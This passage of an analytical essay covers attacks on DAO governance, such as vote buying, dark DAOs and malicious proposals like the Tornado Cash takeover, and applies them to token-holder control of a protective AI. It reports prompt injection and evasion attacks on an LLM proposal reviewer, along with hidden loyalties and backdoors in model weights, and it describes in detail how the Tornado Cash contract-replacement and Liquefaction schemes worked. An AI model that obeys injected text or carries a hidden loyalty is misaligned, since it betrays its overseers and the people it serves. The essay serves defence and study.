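LobbyFi, a newer service, has had more influence. In April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, someone paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for the use of 19.3 million votes at Arbitrum, one of the largest DAOs. The tokens behind those votes were worth $6.5 million. The buyer used them to support Joseph Schiarizzi for a seat on an oversight committee. One participant in *DAO Discussion*, an Arbitrum forum thread on vote buying, calculated that the votes lifted Schiarizzi into the top five of 12 candidates. Only the top three won seats, but the purchased votes could have decided the result if there had been five.

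Later that year the security firm blockful, in *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, announced that it had bought votes for itself in an election to Arbitrum's Security Council. The council can make emergency changes when nine of its 12 members agree, and it can also stop harmful proposals. A forum member said the votes had cost 1.4 ether. Blockful called the purchase a stress test and promised to resign if elected. Delegates who had not yet voted then pushed it out of the winning places.

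The test is only modest evidence that Arbitrum could defend itself. Blockful had told everyone what it was doing, while a real attacker would keep quiet, and votes in that election are final once cast. One seat would not have been enough to do much harm either, since blocking an emergency change takes four. On the other hand, blockful estimated that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million votes, more than LobbyFi had to offer. Blockful also noted that Binance held over 800 million ARB and that a vote could remove council members. Entropy, another participant in the DAO, objected that blockful had created the danger it then wanted to study.

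Arbitrum's delegates disagreed about whether to ban vote markets. Supporters of a ban argued that letting people buy offices would damage trust in the DAO. Opponents replied that holders may do what they like with their tokens and that a ban would push the trade into private deals, where nobody could see who was buying. At Arbitrum, members could identify the purchases and respond. The argument that a ban would hide the trade seems stronger the more feasible secret vote buying is.

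### Dark DAOs

Secret vote buying used to be hard because the buyer could not be sure that the seller would vote as agreed, the seller could not be sure of being paid, and proving that either had kept the bargain would leave evidence. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argued that smart contracts and trusted hardware could solve this. Trusted hardware is a processor that runs a program without letting even its owner see inside or interfere. A dark DAO is a vote-buying scheme that uses such tools to enforce the deal and hide who has taken part.

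*Liquefaction* (2024) describes a working design for buying votes. The seller keeps their tokens in a wallet whose key stays inside a protected program, which enforces rules about who may use the key and for what. The seller gives the buyer's contract the right to sign votes on a particular proposal. The contract privately confirms that the wallet has voting power, casts the vote the buyer wants and pays the seller according to the number of tokens. The seller cannot vote again or sell the same vote twice, because the program withholds that right from them until the vote is over. A simpler version, which turns participation into a tradable token, is easier to use but also easier to detect.

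Other members would see ordinary votes from addresses that have held tokens for years, with no large purchase, new delegate or sudden transfer of tokens. A Compound member could at least have noticed that 29 addresses were receiving large amounts of COMP from exchanges. An analyst might notice that many addresses had begun to vote alike, but a persuasive argument on the forum could also cause that.

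Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active dark DAO in 2024, and no case appears to have come to light since. Dark DAOs are designed to stay hidden, so this is only weak evidence that they are still rare, but there are also practical reasons to think so. Sellers have to move their tokens into unfamiliar wallets, the buyer has to attract enough sellers without publicity, and thieves have had easier options, as at BonkDAO and Term Finance.

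A government that wanted to control a protective AI would have more reason to pay for secrecy, because buying votes openly would warn the people who rely on the AI. With a dark DAO, the vote to weaken the AI's protections would look like the decision of thousands of independent holders.

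## Approving a change that voters cannot read

An attacker who can mislead voters does not have to buy or borrow votes or bribe anyone. DAO members mostly judge a proposal by its description, but the contract runs only the attached code. If the two differ, the DAO can do something its members would have rejected, even when every member votes honestly and every rule works as written.

Cai and colleagues describe several malicious proposals they uncovered. A proposal at Fei DAO was described as a trade of 34,038 tokens for 94,000 DAI with a partner the members had approved before, but its code was written to give an attacker's address the power to replace the project's contracts. A proposal at Pepe Cash described a transfer of about four trillion tokens to a marketing wallet, but the code sent 12.6 trillion to an address the proposer controlled. At Aggregated Finance, a proposal's entire description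 was the letter "a", and its code transferred 90 ether.

The researchers consider such mismatches central to 26 of the 33 documented attacks on DAOs. Those 26 attacks caused losses of about $201 million. Most of that probably comes from the $182 million Beanstalk attack, in which the attacker had borrowed enough votes to win regardless of what the members believed.

Malicious proposals are hard to spot partly because ordinary ones are also badly described. In a study by Cai and colleagues, two experts checked 3,864 proposals and found that 893 (23 percent) contained at least one action the description did not account for. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* applied a stricter test, requiring descriptions to cover every function and every detail, such as the recipient and the amount, and about 90 percent of 25,051 proposals failed. The test also flagged all 13 real attacks in the study,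 but it flags too many ordinary proposals to be of much use to voters.

### Tornado Cash, May 2023

Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, has a DAO whose members lock up TORN tokens to vote. Each proposal is a separate smart contract, and members approve the address where it is stored.

About a week before the attack, someone created many accounts and locked zero TORN from each. People noticed, but according to Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance*, they dismissed it as a failed attack because nothing came of it. The takeover then went as follows:

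1. The attacker bought some TORN and submitted a proposal to penalize relayers, operators who pass on users' withdrawals, for cheating. The description stated that the code used the same logic as an earlier proposal that members had accepted. It was nearly a copy, but the attacker had added a function that could make the contract destroy itself.
2. The members approved the proposal.
3. Before its execution, the attacker triggered the self-destruct function and put a different contract at the same address.
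4. The DAO's contract ran the new code, with the power to edit the DAO's own records. The code credited 10,000 locked TORN to each of the accounts prepared earlier, about 120 of them judging by the total.
5. On May 20, the attacker therefore had 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones.

Replacing a contract at the same address is normally impossible. Composable Security's *Understanding the Tornado Cash Governance Attack* explains how the attacker managed it by combining Ethereum's two ways of assigning addresses. Both use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data:

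Ordinary address = hash(creator's address, counter)

Predictable address = hash(creator's address, chosen number, code)

The counter goes up each time a creator makes a contract, so the creator never gets the same ordinary address twice. A predictable address can be used again, but only for the same code. The attacker made an intermediate contract at a predictable address, and that contract created the proposal at an ordinary one. The attacker then destroyed both, which reset the intermediate contract's counter, and recreated the intermediate contract, unchanged, at its old address. The next contract it made had the same address as the approved proposal but could contain any code.

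Shreves writes in *Governance Exploits in Disguise* that no mechanism existed to detect the substitution. That is true of the switch itself, but the self-destruct function was in the code before the vote, and a careful reader could have asked why a penalty for relayers needed one. An automatic warning would also have been practical. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* examined about 120,000 contract addresses in DAO proposals and found none that could be replaced this way, so a warning would have raised few false alarms.

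Ethereum restricted self-destruction in March 2024, which blocks this exact method, but a proposal can still rely on another contract whose owner can change it. A DAO can protect itself by recording a hash of all the code involved when voting starts and refusing to execute the proposal if the code no longer matches.

The attacker could not access the roughly $275 million in Tornado Cash's main pools, but could redirect new deposits and withdrawals. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the attacker stole 483,000 TORN and swapped most of it for 485 ether, worth about $890,000.

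Within two days, the attacker published a new proposal to cancel the false votes. TORN had fallen by more than 36 percent, and Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reports that it regained over 8 percent after the proposal was published. The attacker still held some TORN and may have wanted to raise its price, but nobody has established the motive. Rekt quoted one member as saying "we don't even have a choice." The proposal passed on May 26 by 517,000 votes to none.

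The takeover lasted less than a week, so it was not capture in the full sense. But the members recovered control only because the attacker let them. With 1.2 million votes, the attacker could have defeated every attempt to remove the false votes. Someone who had taken over a protective AI to silence it would have no reason to give back control.

### Synthetify, October 2023

Deceiving voters is even easier when nobody reads the proposals. Synthetify, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, had fallen into debt after the larger exchange FTX collapsed, and its DAO was inactive. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how an attacker bought enough tokens to make proposals and to hold more than the three biggest holders. Over two months, the attacker submitted more than 20 spam proposals, each open to votes for seven days. Nobody else voted on any of them, which showed the attacker that no one was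 watching. Each proposal cost the attacker very little.

Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after 'attack proposal' goes unnoticed* (2023) describes ten proposals that looked identical. Nine were empty, and the tenth sent about $230,000 to the attacker.

*Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* attributes the lack of opposition to missing documentation. Clearer instructions might have helped a little, but members of a nearly abandoned project had little reason to read proposals. Solana co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko wanted DAOs to have veto councils. When Blockworks asked whether one would have helped, given that nobody had noticed the theft, he said to "pay the council to pay attention."

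Attackers could test a DAO that governs an AI in the same way, by submitting a harmless update with a small undeclared change and waiting to see whether any reviewer reported it. Shreves sees similar probing in a burst of fake giveaway proposals that the Stargaze community received in April 2026.

The DAO could run such tests first. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI developers plant known malicious samples to check that their data filters catch them. A DAO could put harmless discrepancies into trial updates that nobody can install, and replace reviewers who repeatedly miss them.

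### The Tally fault of 2021

A member can understand a proposal and still cast the wrong vote. Many people vote through a website, which prepares a transaction for them to sign. From April 30 to August 19, 2021, a bug at Tally, one such website, turned votes against a proposal into votes in favor. Users did not notice because, as Feichtinger and colleagues explain, they could not easily understand the transaction's contents. Those who did discover the error could not correct it, since a vote on the blockchain is final.

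Each reversed vote changes the margin by two. Suppose members oppose a proposal by 55 votes to 45. If six opponents use the faulty website, the count becomes 51 to 49 in favor, and the proposal passes.

There is no evidence that the Tally bug changed an outcome. But it lasted almost four months on a widely used website, and outsiders could not inspect the site's code. An attacker could alter such a website for a single important vote. Feichtinger and colleagues recommend open-source voting tools. A DAO that governs an AI system should also let members vote through more than one website and check afterwards how the contract recorded their votes.

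### Checking code before a vote

DAOs can make it easier to check a proposal's description against its code, because anyone can test the code in advance. Tally sometimes shows a preview of what a proposal will do, but the proposer supplies it, so voters cannot be sure it is accurate. Cai and colleagues built a system that makes its own previews. It copies the blockchain as it stood just after someone submitted the proposal. On the copy, it casts votes from the addresses of past voters, moves the clock past the waiting periods and executes the proposal. This worked for 9,098 of 10,190 past proposals.

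A language model then compares the effects with the description. When the researchers asked GPT-4o only whether a proposal did anything hidden, it caught 47 percent of the mismatches in a test set. It did much better when it had to quote the sentence in the description that justified each action. For transfers of money and changes of control, that sentence also had to give a specific address, amount or operation. In a larger test, the full system caught 98 percent of mismatches, and 82 percent of its alarms were correct.

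Attackers could still get around the system. The researchers had another model rewrite the descriptions of malicious proposals, and about 20 percent of attempts got past both the system and a simulated voter. The rate rose to about 30 percent when the attacking model had the system's exact instructions. Attackers could also write text aimed at the reviewing model, such as a forged statement of approval. In 68 percent of cases, at least one of four such texts reversed the verdict of an unprotected version. Marking the description as untrusted and telling the model never to follow instructions in it reduced this to 4 percent.

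### Why model weights are different

A skilled person can read a DAO proposal's code line by line because it consists of explicit instructions. An update to an AI model may be a file of hundreds of billions of numbers, and no line in it corresponds to a rule such as "refuse to identify protesters." Nobody can work out how the model will behave by reading the file.

Voters can at least check that they get the file they approved. Neodyme's *How to Hack a DAO* explains how members can do this for an ordinary software upgrade. They build the program themselves from its published source code, confirm that the result is identical to the version awaiting installation, and make sure that nobody can alter that version after the vote. For an AI, the ballot could include a hash of the weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking periodically that the model in use still has the expected hash, ideally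 through hardware that enforces the check. This would expose a switch like the one at Tornado Cash. The operators' standing instructions to the model need a hash too, because changing them can alter its behavior even if the weights stay the same.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one voters approved, so it would not reveal a hidden loyalty already in the model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a sophisticated hidden loyalty from a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. The sophisticated kind would need no trigger and could affect the model's behavior in many situations. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time were not yet capable of such loyalties but might be soon.

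### Defenses against hidden loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining several defenses, because none is enough alone. One is a thorough record of the training data. For each item, developers would note where it came from and when they collected it, or which AI model generated it. They would also require several people to authorize any change to the data, and log every change where nobody can overwrite it. Few voters would read such a record, but investigators could use it to look for the source of a harmful behavior.

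Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. If they cryptographically sign each checkpoint along with its data sources, settings and test results, anyone checking the finished model can detect unauthorized changes between stages. Several people should have to approve the model's release, and someone independent should confirm that the released model matches the signed one. A signature identifies who approved the model, but it does not prove that they were honest or knew what was in it.

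Independent auditors can test how the model responds to requests or, with access to its weights, examine how it works internally. Banerjee and Aarne want both kinds of test throughout training, not only at the end, but even a thorough audit can miss a hidden loyalty.

Reproducible training would come closest to the software checks that Neodyme describes. If the same data and settings always produced the same weights, an auditor could repeat the training and compare hashes. But training the same model twice usually gives different weights, and saving enough information to retrace every step would take an enormous amount of storage. Repeating a whole training run could also cost about as much as the original, though auditors might repeat only randomly chosen segments between checkpoints.

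Successfully repeating the training run would prove that the developer used the stated data and settings. But if someone had planted harmful material in that data, the repeated run would produce the same harmful model, so auditors would still need to examine the data. Banerjee and Aarne consider the whole field, from securing data to auditing models, significantly underdeveloped. A DAO that took over an AI today could not count on these defenses to work.

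### Control of the evaluators

Voters who cannot judge an update themselves have to rely on people who can. This is not inherently wrong, since patients similarly rely on regulators to test medicines, but it gives an attacker another target. Suppose 10,000 token holders always follow the advice of one laboratory. Buying a majority of the votes might cost billions of dollars, while bribing or threatening the laboratory's director would cost far less. The token holders would approve the attacker's update in good faith, and the result would look like broad support.

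The developer should not control the evaluators either. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. An outside laboratory is not much better if the developer chooses it, pays it and decides what it may examine. Token holders could appoint the evaluators instead, but an attacker might target the appointment. A routine vote to renew a laboratory's contract would probably attract less attention than a vote on the AI, so it needs equally strong protection.

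Honest evaluators may also disagree about political questions as well as technical ones. Banerjee and Aarne warn that government assessments of political bias in AI could easily become politicized, because people disagree about what counts as neutral. People disagree at least as much about which rights an AI should protect and how far it should go to protect them. Evaluators can measure how often an AI refuses a certain kind of request, but the voters have to decide whether it should refuse.

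Using several evaluators, chosen and paid by different bodies, would make corruption harder. If there were three evaluators and all had to approve an update, an attacker would need to corrupt all three to pass a bad one, but only one to block an urgent repair. If two approvals were enough, either attack would require corrupting two evaluators. The second rule seems better for most updates, as long as voters can read the dissenting report. The evaluators also shouldn't all rely on the same AI model for their tests, since a flaw in it could mislead them all. Banerjee and Aarne similarly suggest that governments could buy AI from several developers and use the systems to check one another's work.

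Complete openness would create other problems. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters confidential so that attackers cannot design material to pass through them. Publishing the weights would also let anyone copy and retrain the model. A reasonable compromise is to give evaluators confidential access and publish their findings, along with a hash of what they examined. Voters would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would know whom they were trusting and on what basis.

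### What an informed ballot would include

The method that Cai and colleagues used for code suggests a standard for AI updates: the description should account for every significant change in the AI's behavior. Suppose a developer describes an update as an improvement in translation. Evaluators find that the AI used to refuse 99 percent of requests to identify protesters and now refuses 90 percent. Better translation does not explain the drop, so the developer should have to account for it before voting starts. An informed ballot would need at least the following:

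| Information on the ballot | Why voters need it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights, standing instructions and supporting software | To confirm that operators install what voters approved |
| A plain list of intended changes, including any loss of protection | To judge the purpose of the update |
| Results of the same tests on the old and new versions, with unexplained differences marked | To see effects the developer did not mention |
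| Training data added or removed, and any gaps in the records | To know what might have caused a change |
| Each evaluator's findings, access, funding and appointing body | To decide how much to trust the advice |
| What happens if the update fails, and how to restore the old version | To compare the update with the real alternative |

The developer should not write the summary or choose the tests alone, because the ballot would then have the same weakness as the previews that proposers supply to Tally. The summary also has to be short. Neodyme observes that voters often skim proposals or copy other people's votes, and a 200-page evaluation would make both more common.

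Cai and colleagues suggest making the quorum for high-impact proposals depend on an audit. A DAO that governs an AI could require far more votes for an update if the update's training records are incomplete or an evaluator opposes it. Members could still approve an urgent repair with imperfect evidence, but a handful of voters could not accept an unexplained change for everyone.

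## Delays, vetoes and emergency halts

A DAO that has approved a harmful proposal may still avoid the damage if the change takes effect only after a delay, or if someone can cancel it or halt the whole system. These safeguards work even when nobody has read the proposal and votes are cheap to acquire, but they depend on a few people being attentive and honest.

### Safeguards in 48 DAOs

Pahari and colleagues, most of them at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, compared the rules of 48 DAOs in the study that traced the Compound buyers' votes. They chose DAOs with governance contracts on Ethereum and the largest treasuries in May 2024, excluding any that reserved decisions for a small group or had held no vote in the previous six months. The sample therefore omits the small and dormant projects that attackers robbed repeatedly in 2026. Some of the 48 may also have changed their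 rules since the sample was taken.

Half of the DAOs vote on the blockchain, where anyone can execute a proposal that has passed. The other half vote on a free website and rely on a trusted party, usually a multisig, to carry out the result. That party can block any proposal by not executing it.

| Safeguard | How it works | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may propose | Only large holders or trusted members can submit proposals | All but two DAOs |
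| Delay before voting | Opponents have time to organize | 11 DAOs waited one to seven days, while eight started almost at once |
| Protection against last-minute votes | Voting continues for longer if the quorum is reached late, or the last day is for votes against only | Four DAOs |
| Delay before execution | Users can withdraw their money, and opponents can react | 15 of the 24 that vote on the blockchain, for one to three days |
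| Vetoer | A named address, usually a multisig, can cancel a proposal | 11 DAOs that vote on the blockchain |
| Trusted executor | A multisig decides whether to carry out the result | Nearly all of the 24 that vote on a website |

Fifteen of the 48 DAOs had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Seven of those also had the other two weaknesses that the Compound buyers exploited: newly bought tokens carried votes immediately, and a burst of votes at the deadline could decide the result. The seven were Uniswap, Radicle, Gitcoin, Silo, Ampleforth, Hop and Cryptex.

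Some DAOs were more attractive targets than others. Buying enough votes at Uniswap would be expensive, whereas Ampleforth's treasury was worth far more than its delegated votes.

### What a delay can do

A delay before execution best protects people who can withdraw their money before a hostile change takes effect, such as those with savings in a lending service. The DAO's own treasury can't be withdrawn this way, so a delay protects it only if someone notices the attack in time and has the power to stop it.

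An attack can take longer to notice than expected. On July 7, 2022, an attacker targeted YAM with a proposal hidden from its members, and The Block reports that nobody detected it for two days. A one-day delay would have been too short if it had been YAM's only protection.

ENS had a two-day delay, but its members could cancel a passed proposal only by passing another one. The second proposal had to go through the same stages as the attacker's and would have finished too late.

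A delay can also protect members from their own hasty decisions. In June 2022, members of Solend, a lending service on the Solana blockchain, approved "emergency powers" to take over the account of a large borrower close to default. Knight and Nelson (2022), in *Solana DeFi platform votes to reverse 'emergency powers'*, report that a second vote the next day revoked those powers with 99.8 percent in favor. It also lengthened future voting periods to one day.

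### Vetoes in practice

Pahari and colleagues also reviewed the 28 incidents in the survey by Feichtinger and colleagues and judged that different governance rules would have prevented 16. The attacker exploited a bug in the governance contract in six of those and acquired tokens in the other ten. Five of these ten attacks failed, and in each case a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out.

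Yuan Finance also had a vetoer, but the attack on it was one of the five that succeeded. If the other four DAOs had no such party, as the study's wording suggests, then attackers failed in five of six attempts where a trusted party existed and succeeded in all four where none did. The difference is large, but ten cases are very few, and a DAO that appoints a vetoer may be better run in other ways. Voters at Indexed Finance defeated their first attacker without a trusted party, though Feichtinger and colleagues attribute this to luck.

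The benefit of vetoes could be larger than these cases suggest, because lists of attacks leave out the ones that vetoes deterred. Pahari and colleagues argue that a vetoer would have discouraged the Compound buyers from trying at all.

At Yuan Finance, the vetoer did not act while someone with 4 percent of the tokens voted through a change of control. Pahari and colleagues conclude that vetoers must follow every proposal and recognize malicious ones before execution. An unused veto may even do harm if members relax because they think someone else is checking the proposals.

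#### Venus, September 2021

At Venus, a lending service, the veto worked but angered many of the people it protected. A group calling itself Team Bravo asked for 1.9 million of Venus's XVS tokens, worth $60.8 million, over five years, and for the same powers as the original team. It promised 900,000 tokens to those who voted in favor. The Block's *Binance Smart Chain's Venus Project squashes hostile takeover attempt* (2021) reports that the proposal passed by 1.29 million votes to 1.19 million, with 16 addresses in favor and 39 against. The address that had deployed Venus's contracts then cancelled the proposal.

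Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, regarded the proposal as a hostile takeover but was surprised by how it ended, asking "They have that power?" in a tweet quoted by ForkLog (2021). The Venus team replied that it had used a "Governance Guardian" reserved for emergencies and would keep the power. According to ChainCatcher's *The controversy over the Venus-induced voting proposal* (2021), some members praised the team, but more accused it of cheating. Members already had reasons for distrust, because Venus had lost nearly $100 million in May after a large holder manipulated the price of XVS, and users had questioned the team's conduct.

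The team seems to have been right to cancel the proposal, because it offered voters a share of the money it requested, so the majority vote was poor evidence of what members thought was good for Venus. But the team could have cancelled an honest proposal just as easily, and many members apparently learned of this power only when the team used it.

#### A warning from Binance

Outsiders with no formal power over a DAO can sometimes help it. Crowdfund Insider's *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* relays Binance's account of a case the exchange announced in August 2026. Its monitoring system flagged a proposal that threatened a treasury of about $1.2 million, less than 48 hours before the proposal could take effect. Binance told the project to rally votes against it and contacted other exchanges that listed the token, which suspended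 deposits to make it harder for a thief to sell. The members voted the proposal down.

Binance named neither the project nor the token, so outsiders cannot check the story. It is believable because a similar warning saved the hyUSD token earlier in the year. But a DAO would be unwise to depend on such help. In late October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance itself, and Binance's *Security Incident Update* gives an engineer's compromised laptop as the suspected entry point. Binance also holds enough of its customers' tokens to sway votes at several DAOs, so it could itself be a threat to them.

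### The Neutron attack of September 2026

Neutron belongs to Cosmos, a family of blockchains that can send tokens to one another. It had been in maintenance mode since June 2026, but its token holders could still vote, and their votes could override the owners of its applications.

The attacker's proposal, titled "AIATO: AI Agent Takeover", looked like an experiment with AI in blockchain governance. It contained 11 commands to replace the administrators of contracts at two applications, Astroport and Drop (Antipov, 2026, *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак*). A multisig normally controlled access to these contracts, but a successful vote of Neutron's token holders could override it.

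About an hour before voting closed, the attacker uploaded code with a function called withdraw_all. With about 11 minutes left, the attacker bought 31.62 million NTRN, Neutron's governance token, for $20,199 and staked them to gain voting power. After the proposal passed, the attacker replaced the code of ten contracts and began to empty them. The active phase of the attack took about 24 minutes.

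The security firm GoPlus estimated that all staked NTRN was worth about $113,000, roughly one-eightieth of the $9.4 million it could be used to control. According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026), the proposal was on an expedited track, as Beanstalk's emergency vote had been. Neutron also counted tokens that the attacker staked during voting. A snapshot taken when voting opened would have prevented the purchase from adding votes, and a one-day delay before execution would have allowed time to respond.

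The response came after the theft. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, reports that pausing Neutron trapped about $5 million there. The attacker had already moved 1.2 million ATOM, worth over $2.2 million, to the Cosmos Hub, the blockchain whose currency is ATOM. On September 22 the Hub's validators, who run the computers that produce its blocks, shut it down. It stayed down for 24 hours and 48 minutes.

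The validators then moved the attacker's ATOM to a multisig they controlled so they could return it. White gives the amount as 1.73 million ATOM, but Antipov's figure of 1,227,121 is more likely because it matches the other reports. About $1.8 million had reached Ethereum, where the validators had no power, and another $300,000 was still in transit and due to be sent back. With the ATOM, these sums come to about $9.3 million, close to the $9.5 million the attack had exposed.

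The attacker therefore got away with about a fifth of the money. Stopping the rest left all the Hub's users without it for a day, even though nobody had attacked the Hub itself.

### The reversal of The DAO theft

The oldest and best-known rescue of this kind involved The DAO, an investment fund that raised more than $150 million in ether in the spring of 2016. By June 14, programmers had pointed out a flaw in its code and proposed repairs, which still needed the members' approval. On June 17, an attacker used the flaw to move 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund and worth some $50 million, into a separate account.

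The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing money from that account for several weeks. Volunteers used the time to secure the rest of the fund while people argued over what to do. Some said the attack was valid because it broke no rule in the code. On July 20 most of the people who ran Ethereum switched to a version of the blockchain that moved the ether to an address where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused to switch and kept running the original version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

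In both rescues, the people who ran the underlying blockchain acted on their own judgment, not on the result of an ordinary vote. Holders of NTRN did not order the Cosmos Hub to stop, and The DAO's members could not have rewritten Ethereum. BNB Chain's operators also acted on their own judgment in 2022, after a hacker seized almost $560 million. The Block's *BNB Chain governance to decide what will happen to hacked funds* reports that the team had all 44 validators stop the blockchain. Token holders voted only afterwards, on what to do with the money still in the hacker's address.

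Most victims cannot expect such help. The DAO held nearly 14 percent of all ether, so its collapse threatened everyone on Ethereum, but nobody reversed the theft from Beanstalk six years later. A rescue also works only while the rescuers can still reach the stolen property. Data-center operators could shut down a captured AI, much as validators shut down a blockchain, and restore an earlier version, but they could not recall a copy of the weights taken elsewhere or undo the arrest of a protester the AI had identified.

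### When the guardian is the threat

The people who cancelled Team Bravo's proposal and halted the Cosmos Hub could act quickly because they did not have to ask the members, but an attacker who controls such a group can also act without asking them.

A rescue can require broad powers, as Arbitrum's Security Council showed in April 2026. After a theft from the project KelpDAO, the council froze 30,766 ether held by the thief. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) values this at about $71.2 million and quotes Arbitrum's statement that the council acted with input from law enforcement. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced a core contract with one that could impersonate the thief's address, used it to move the ether, then restored the original. Arbitrum's governance must make a further decision before the ether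 can be released.

Members who replied to the announcement mostly approved, but several asked what would stop the council from using this power in a less clear case. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that someone could use the same method to impersonate any address. Another member called the council's authority narrow, but Greenfield had the better argument, because the council had chosen to use its power narrowly and nobody could point to a published rule requiring it to. Greenfield also mentioned the opposite problem of acting too slowly. In the same crisis, the lending service Aave relied on its normal votes and could not adjust its settings in time, with about $8 billion exposed.

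#### Blocking and changing

A common reply is that a guardian should be able to block changes but not make them, and ENS tried to build such a guardian. In the proposal *Security Council*, alextnetto.eth warned that the treasury was growing while holders delegated a shrinking share of the tokens. At times, an attacker could have gained up to three times the cost of buying control. As a stopgap, ENS had delegated 3.8 million tokens to a contract that could only vote against proposals. Members then approved a council of eight people, any four of whom can cancel a proposal during the two-day delay.

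The timelock had no role limited to cancelling proposals. The role that allowed cancelling also let its holder queue proposals, so four corrupt council members could have used it to rob the treasury. The designers therefore had the council act through a simple contract that passes only cancellations to the timelock.

An attacker who captured the ENS council would gain no access to the DAO's funds. Moonwell's emergency multisig has broader power. According to MEXC, two of its three signers can bypass the timelock and return control of the project to its legitimate governance address. If the contract fixes that address in advance, the signers can do little harm, but if they can choose a different one, two of them could take over the project.

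Even so, a veto can be used for capture. The ENS proposal acknowledges that someone who controlled the council could cancel every proposal, including one to remove the council. Better drafting would not solve this, because any council strong enough to resist a bought majority can also resist an honest one. If an ordinary vote could dismiss the council immediately, an attacker with a majority would dismiss it before robbing the treasury.

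ENS uses an expiry date to limit how long a captured council can obstruct the DAO. After two years, anyone can end the council's power by calling a function in the contract, so attackers also know when the protection may lapse.

Requiring more council members to agree also involves a trade-off, because it makes the council's power harder to misuse but easier to obstruct. At ENS, an attacker needs four of the eight members to block every proposal and five to stop the council from acting. Arbitrum's nine-of-12 rule makes misuse much harder than obstruction, since misuse takes nine members and obstruction takes four. A vote buyer would want the council to stay passive, while someone who benefits from the status quo would want it to block proposals.

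Blocking a treasury's payments usually leaves the money where it was. The council could still refuse to let the DAO pay anyone until the council got a share, but a thief would generally prefer an easier target. A protective AI is different because its current version may already be flawed. If the AI has a hidden loyalty, the person it serves needs only to block the update that would remove that loyalty. A government that has found a way to make the AI identify protesters would also want to block a fix. The power to block updates is therefore fairly safe while the AI has no serious flaws, and becomes more dangerous each time someone discovers one.

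### Delays and halts for a protective AI

A delay before an AI update takes effect gives independent evaluators time to look for changes that the developer did not declare. It also gives people who rely on the AI time to stop confiding in it, much as depositors can withdraw their savings. These benefits would justify a delay of weeks for most updates, especially any that change what the AI will refuse to do.

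The same delay leaves known flaws unrepaired. The DAO's members had a repair ready for approval three days before the theft. Shared control can slow a repair further, even after everyone agrees on it. An upgrade of the Cosmos Hub exposed a security flaw. Developers soon had a fix, but CryptoSlate's *Major v17 update causes 4-hour Cosmos Hub downtime, ATOM token stable* reports that the blockchain could not resume until most validators had installed it. An AI running in many independent data centers would have the same problem, and each center would remain vulnerable until it installed the repair.

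Letting updates that add protections take effect immediately, and delaying only those that remove them, is risky because it can be hard to tell the two apart. Suppose an update makes the AI refuse any question about the police, supposedly to prevent violence. It adds a refusal, but it also takes help away from people whom the police have mistreated. Through a series of apparently cautious updates, an attacker could make the AI refuse everything, leaving it useless to the people it was meant to protect.

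Halts are an even bigger problem. Pausing a blockchain that holds money is inconvenient but usually safe. CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026) reports that the validators halted the chain again around the start of December 2026 to repair a flaw that nobody had exploited. But if an AI warns the public about abuses of power, halting it at the wrong moment does what its enemies want. A government planning mass arrests might need the AI to be off for only a day.

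| Power over the AI | Use by an honest holder | Use by a captured holder |
|---|---|---|
| Delay an update | Gives evaluators time to find hidden changes | Leaves a known flaw open |
| Cancel an update | Stops a harmful change that voters approved | Blocks repairs and its own removal |
| Restore the previous version | Undoes a harmful update quickly | Brings back a flaw that an update had fixed |
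| Halt the AI | Stops a model that is doing harm | Silences the AI when people need it |

Of these powers, restoring the previous version seems best for most emergencies, because it keeps the AI available. But every version of a model may be too dangerous to run, so someone also needs the power to halt it entirely.

The power to halt the AI should be harder to use than the council's other powers, and it should expire automatically. For example, six of nine council members could be allowed to halt the AI for 12 hours, with the halt made public at once and only a separate body able to extend it. An attacker would then have to corrupt six people for a short halt and a second group for a longer one. However, a malfunctioning AI might come back online while the second body was still debating. The council members should also live in several countries. The ENS proposal requires members whose identities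 are known and who live in places with a solid legal system, which deters theft but makes it easy for a government to find and pressure them.

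## AI networks that claim token-holder control

Some AI projects have sold tokens and called themselves decentralized without giving token holders any vote on the software. In a DAO with guardians, by contrast, members' votes take effect unless the guardians overrule them. These AI projects are still the closest existing thing to a token-governed AI. The best documented is Bittensor, whose developers have published its rules in some detail.

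### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor is a network that pays strangers in its own currency, TAO, to do machine-learning work. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes it as the largest decentralized AI project by market value, at about $2.1 billion at the time. The network consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts, translating or storing files. A subnet's creator decides what the workers must do and how others judge the results.

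Bittensor calls the workers miners. Validators set them tasks and score their answers. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the amount of TAO that it and its supporters have committed. Ordinary holders can delegate TAO to a validator and receive part of its earnings. In the period Lui and Sun studied, 41 percent of newly issued TAO went to miners, 41 percent to validators and their supporters, and 18 percent to the creators of subnets.

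Every 360 blocks, the blockchain combines the validators' scores using Yuma Consensus. For each miner, it finds the stake-weighted median, which is roughly the highest score for which validators with at least half the stake gave a score at least that high. It lowers any score above the median to that level, then weights the scores by stake, adds them up and pays the miners accordingly.

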